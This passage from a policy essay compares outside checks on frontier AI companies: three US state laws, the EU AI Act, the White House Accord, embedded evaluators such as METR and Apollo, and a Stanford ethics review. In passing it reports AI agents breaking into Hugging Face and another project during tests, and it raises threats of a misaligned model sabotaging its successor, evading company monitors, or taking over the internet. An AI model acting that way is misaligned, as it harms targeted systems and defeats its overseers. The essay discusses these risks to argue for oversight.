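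Tooze complains more generally that historical comparisons tend to console us. When people talk about the nuclear arms race, they're usually thinking of how the world survived it. The history of research abuse can be consoling in the same way, since it runs from scandal to exposure to reform. But the reforms came after the injuries, in Tuskegee's case forty years after the study began. A bad enough AI disaster might leave nobody alive to hold hearings or make reforms.

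Comparing frontier AI development to building the atomic bomb raises different questions from comparing it to research abuse, even though the Manhattan Project also sponsored the first plutonium injections. Whether the United States should have built the bomb depends on judgments about Germany, Japan and the decades that followed. It is much easier to judge that a doctor at Oak Ridge should not have injected Ebb Cade with plutonium without telling him, even if the bomb was necessary. An AI company could likewise be right that somebody careful has to build this technology and still be wrong to release a particular model or hide a particular test.

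## Which checks carry over to frontier AI

If a company makes a mistake like that, someone outside it needs the evidence to notice and the power to act. As of early December 2026, three American states, the European Union, the White House and some of the companies have arranged or promised outside checks on frontier AI. These checks differ most in who chooses the reviewer and whether anyone but the company can stop the work.

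### A check for each argument

When someone claims that a risk is necessary, an independent reviewer should look for a safer route. Review boards do this when they ask whether a less dangerous procedure would answer the same question. An AI reviewer could compare a planned public release with a narrower one, perhaps only to hospitals and laboratories, and estimate how much the narrower release would delay the promised cures. Requiring this comparison for every product would be unreasonable, but it is reasonable when a company cites cures to defend a serious risk. None of the laws and agreements discussed below clearly requires it.

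The rivalry argument needs an assessment of the rival by somebody other than its competitors, such as the American government's tests of DeepSeek's model. Each side also needs a way to learn whether the other is keeping its promises. In the earlier example of two countries, A did better by holding back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that B would hold back too. Suppose A starts out 50% sure, and inspectors would catch a cheating B 80% of the time without ever accusing an honest one. If they find nothing, A's confidence rises to

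0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

which is enough. Inspectors with a 50% chance of catching B would bring A exactly to two-thirds. If A started out only 20% sure, they would need a chance of 87.5%. So inspection doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be much better between countries that distrust each other.

Article IX of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give an international agency intrusive powers. The agency could interview researchers, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and keep its own auditors inside high-risk organizations. The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which would let each country warn the other but not inspect it.

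A rule that binds all developers would answer the claim that frontier AI is inevitable, because no developer could then say that the others would carry on. Expert self-governance needs a check from reviewers whom the developer doesn't choose, pay or dismiss, unlike the review at the hospital in Brooklyn, which the hospital's own doctors ran.

Secrecy needs several remedies. Reviewers with security clearances can read what the public can't. Each redaction could also have a deadline for the company to publish the material or show that it still has a good reason to withhold it. The plutonium files had no such deadline, and they stayed secret for decades. Employees who report problems also need protection, because reviewers may not know what to ask for until an employee speaks up.

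### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three deal with frontier models and the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

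Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the big developers operate in these states as well as everywhere else. The laws are the closest thing the United States has to a rule for every developer, but they mostly bind each company to a framework it wrote itself.

Only Illinois requires an audit. Advocates wanted audits in California and New York too, but neither final law requires them. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm MS Law Group, the auditor must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore get a favorable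 audit. The company also picks its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

Companies will at least find it harder to weaken their frameworks quietly. Under the Illinois law, a developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). When it releases a new model, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, even if they were not involved at all.

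Under California's law, a company that redacts a published safety document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, during which an investigator could still read what the company removed. Illinois also requires companies to keep unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

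California also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. They can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. But SB 53 lists who they may report to: the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. A researcher fired for talking to an outside evaluator such as METR probably couldn't rely on this protection, though a small amendment could add outside evaluators to the list.

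Penalties are low for companies this rich. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half hour. None of the three laws requires an official to approve a model before its release.

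### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators much more power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

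The Act has a gap, though, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is debatable how far that exclusion extends when the same model later goes on sale. But the Act may not cover a model at all if a company keeps it for its own researchers, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### The White House Accord

The White House has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration now uses for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

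1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This is a sensible design, and it covers training, which the European law may not. But the accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

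The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on December 3, after a meeting with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

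The auditors may therefore arrive a month before any minimum standards exist, and the six companies may each write different ones, though they did agree to meet regularly about common standards. The bigger weakness is that the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise without ever receiving a report.

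The government's AI task force may improve on this. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to evaluate the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. China's progress is not among these subjects, so their evaluation may not test the rivalry argument. That is a missed opportunity, because the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and could presumably get an assessment of China's progress from people who don't sell AI.

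### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies already give outsiders more access than American law requires. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators who would check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators.

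Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). But *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. This is an improvement, because Anthropic did have a veto over METR's review of the August risk report.

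Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. While only employees are using a misaligned model, it might also sabotage its successor. And an evaluator who sees only the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the events of July support it.

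OpenAI's version is more limited. Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad the agreements exist but thinks they fall short of that promise. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and the team will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

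A stranger rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

Another of the four, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign, but OpenAI may still want to buy Goodfire, so Goodfire is not a fully independent reviewer.

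Gyges (2026) is probably the harshest critic of these arrangements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared center that hosts some of those employees. Rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

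METR's conduct answers part of this. It has published criticism of Anthropic, and it reported in August that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can raise money. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. National banks fund the federal agency that supervises them through fees, and that works tolerably well because a bank can't choose or remove its supervisor. Anthropic can choose METR and can also remove it, so embedding would be a much stronger check if a law required it.

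### The law Anthropic wants

Anthropic is asking for such a law. In his November essay, Amodei lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. His earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives more detail on testing and proposes regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to safeguards against political favoritism.

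The third party could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Using private organizations could repeat a weakness of review boards, because a developer whose model failed with one evaluator might try another. The government could prevent that by assigning the evaluator, or by making the developer disclose every test it commissioned.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer may see | Who can stop the work | What becomes public |
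|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | No outside review required | Nobody | Not applicable | Only the company, before release | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | The company | The company | Evidence that it follows its framework | Only the company, before release | Also a summary of the audit |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | Documents, the model, source code if needed | The Commission, once the model is on the market | No regular report on evaluations |
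| White House Accord | The company | The company | Not fixed | The company | No public report promised |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR raises its own money | Nearly what an employee sees | Anthropic | METR's results, with redactions |
| Anthropic's proposed law | The government, or the developer from an approved list | Not settled | Test results, plus embedded access | The government, at release | Not settled |

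Only the EU currently has a reviewer that the company doesn't choose and can't overrule, but that reviewer, the European Commission, may have power only once the model goes on sale. METR sees more, and sooner, but can't stop anything. A better arrangement would give an evaluator with METR's access the right to call in a regulator with the Commission's powers, and let that regulator halt a training run.

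### A trial at Stanford

Ordinary review boards must disregard what society later does with a discovery. Stanford University tried an Ethics and Society Review that does consider this, and it covered 41 AI research proposals in its first year (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

Researchers applying to a Stanford institute for a grant first had to write a short statement naming their project's main risks to society, giving principles for reducing them, and explaining how the design followed those principles. For example, an AI system that helps students stay in school might learn to focus on those who are easiest to keep. The researchers could bring in someone who studies disadvantaged students and test whether the system works for those students too.

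The institute first judged the proposals on scientific merit. A panel from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and history then read the ones the institute wanted to fund. The panel could suggest changes, ask for another round, or in rare cases recommend against a grant. The institute kept the final decision, but released the money only after the review was complete. About 16 of the 41 proposals went through at least one more round, including all the large ones and 29% of the smaller ones. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

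In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging because researchers usually complain about committees, but people who depend on an institute for grants have some reason to avoid criticizing its rules. The survey also measured opinions rather than harm, a limitation it shares with sixty years of evidence on review boards. Stanford's institute kept the process for later grants.

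The panel talked to researchers before they had settled on data and methods, when changes were still easy to make. An AI company could do the same before a large training run. Researchers took part because Stanford had money they wanted, and that incentive would be harder to reproduce.

### What has to change

Frontier AI companies raise billions from investors and don't need grants from a university or the Public Health Service, so they wouldn't worry much about losing federal research money, the threat that has backed review boards since 1966. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie review to something else that teams want, such as permission to hire. Computing power would work even better, because no team can train a large model without it. But the company would still control whether to withhold these things, so outsiders need a threat of their own. A license to sell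 the model is the obvious candidate, since even a company as rich as Boeing can't sell an airliner without the regulator's certificate.

Individual consent doesn't carry over to risks that everybody shares, and elected governments have to decide about those instead. But it can still work where a test endangers specific people. A company that wants to see whether its agents can break into real software could recruit projects that agree to be targets, tell their maintainers when the test starts, and let them stop it. Those maintainers would have more protection than the one whose project Mythos 5 attacked in July.

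Reviewing one project at a time doesn't carry over well either. A medical trial has a written plan, a fixed number of subjects and an end, but an AI company keeps training a model, connects it to new tools, and uses it to build the next one. A company that releases a new model every two months will have released five or six by the time of an annual audit. The reviewer has to examine the ongoing process, as METR is starting to do at Anthropic, and needs a list of changes that the company can't make without asking first.

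### Objections to compulsory audits

Audits might protect large firms from competition, because small firms can less easily afford them. Illinois mostly avoids this problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached that threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion, while a start-up with $20 million would pay nothing. But a new developer with rich backers and no customers could train a very dangerous model and stay exempt. Amodei's threshold is based on computing power, so it would cover that developer. A government that adopts it could pay for the first audit, which would cost very little compared with the training run.

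Reviewers could also leak secrets or have them stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. This risk is a good reason to have evaluators work on the company's own machines, as Anthropic does, but not to keep them out, because six more people with access add little to the risk from everyone who already has it.

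David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, calls unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026). Amodei shares some of this worry. He argues that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written too early can miss the real danger and create pointless paperwork, so Anthropic at first asked only for transparency. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, though he would limit the government's power to the four dangers he names.

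Review doesn't have to take long. An embedded evaluator can work while training continues, and a law could give the regulator 30 days to object to a release. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. If a new model helped discover a drug, a 30-day review of the model would add about 1% to that time, and probably less if chemists could use the model during the review. Someone who mainly wants cures sooner would do better to speed up drug approval, which Amodei also recommends.

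There is also a shortage of people who can audit a frontier model. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report that participants in a discussion of this summer's international AI summits generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes. MultiState notes that Illinois has left about a year and a half to train auditors before its audits begin. That is reasonable for a new profession, but Amodei fears a takeover of the internet that could come by September 2027, months before the first compulsory audit.
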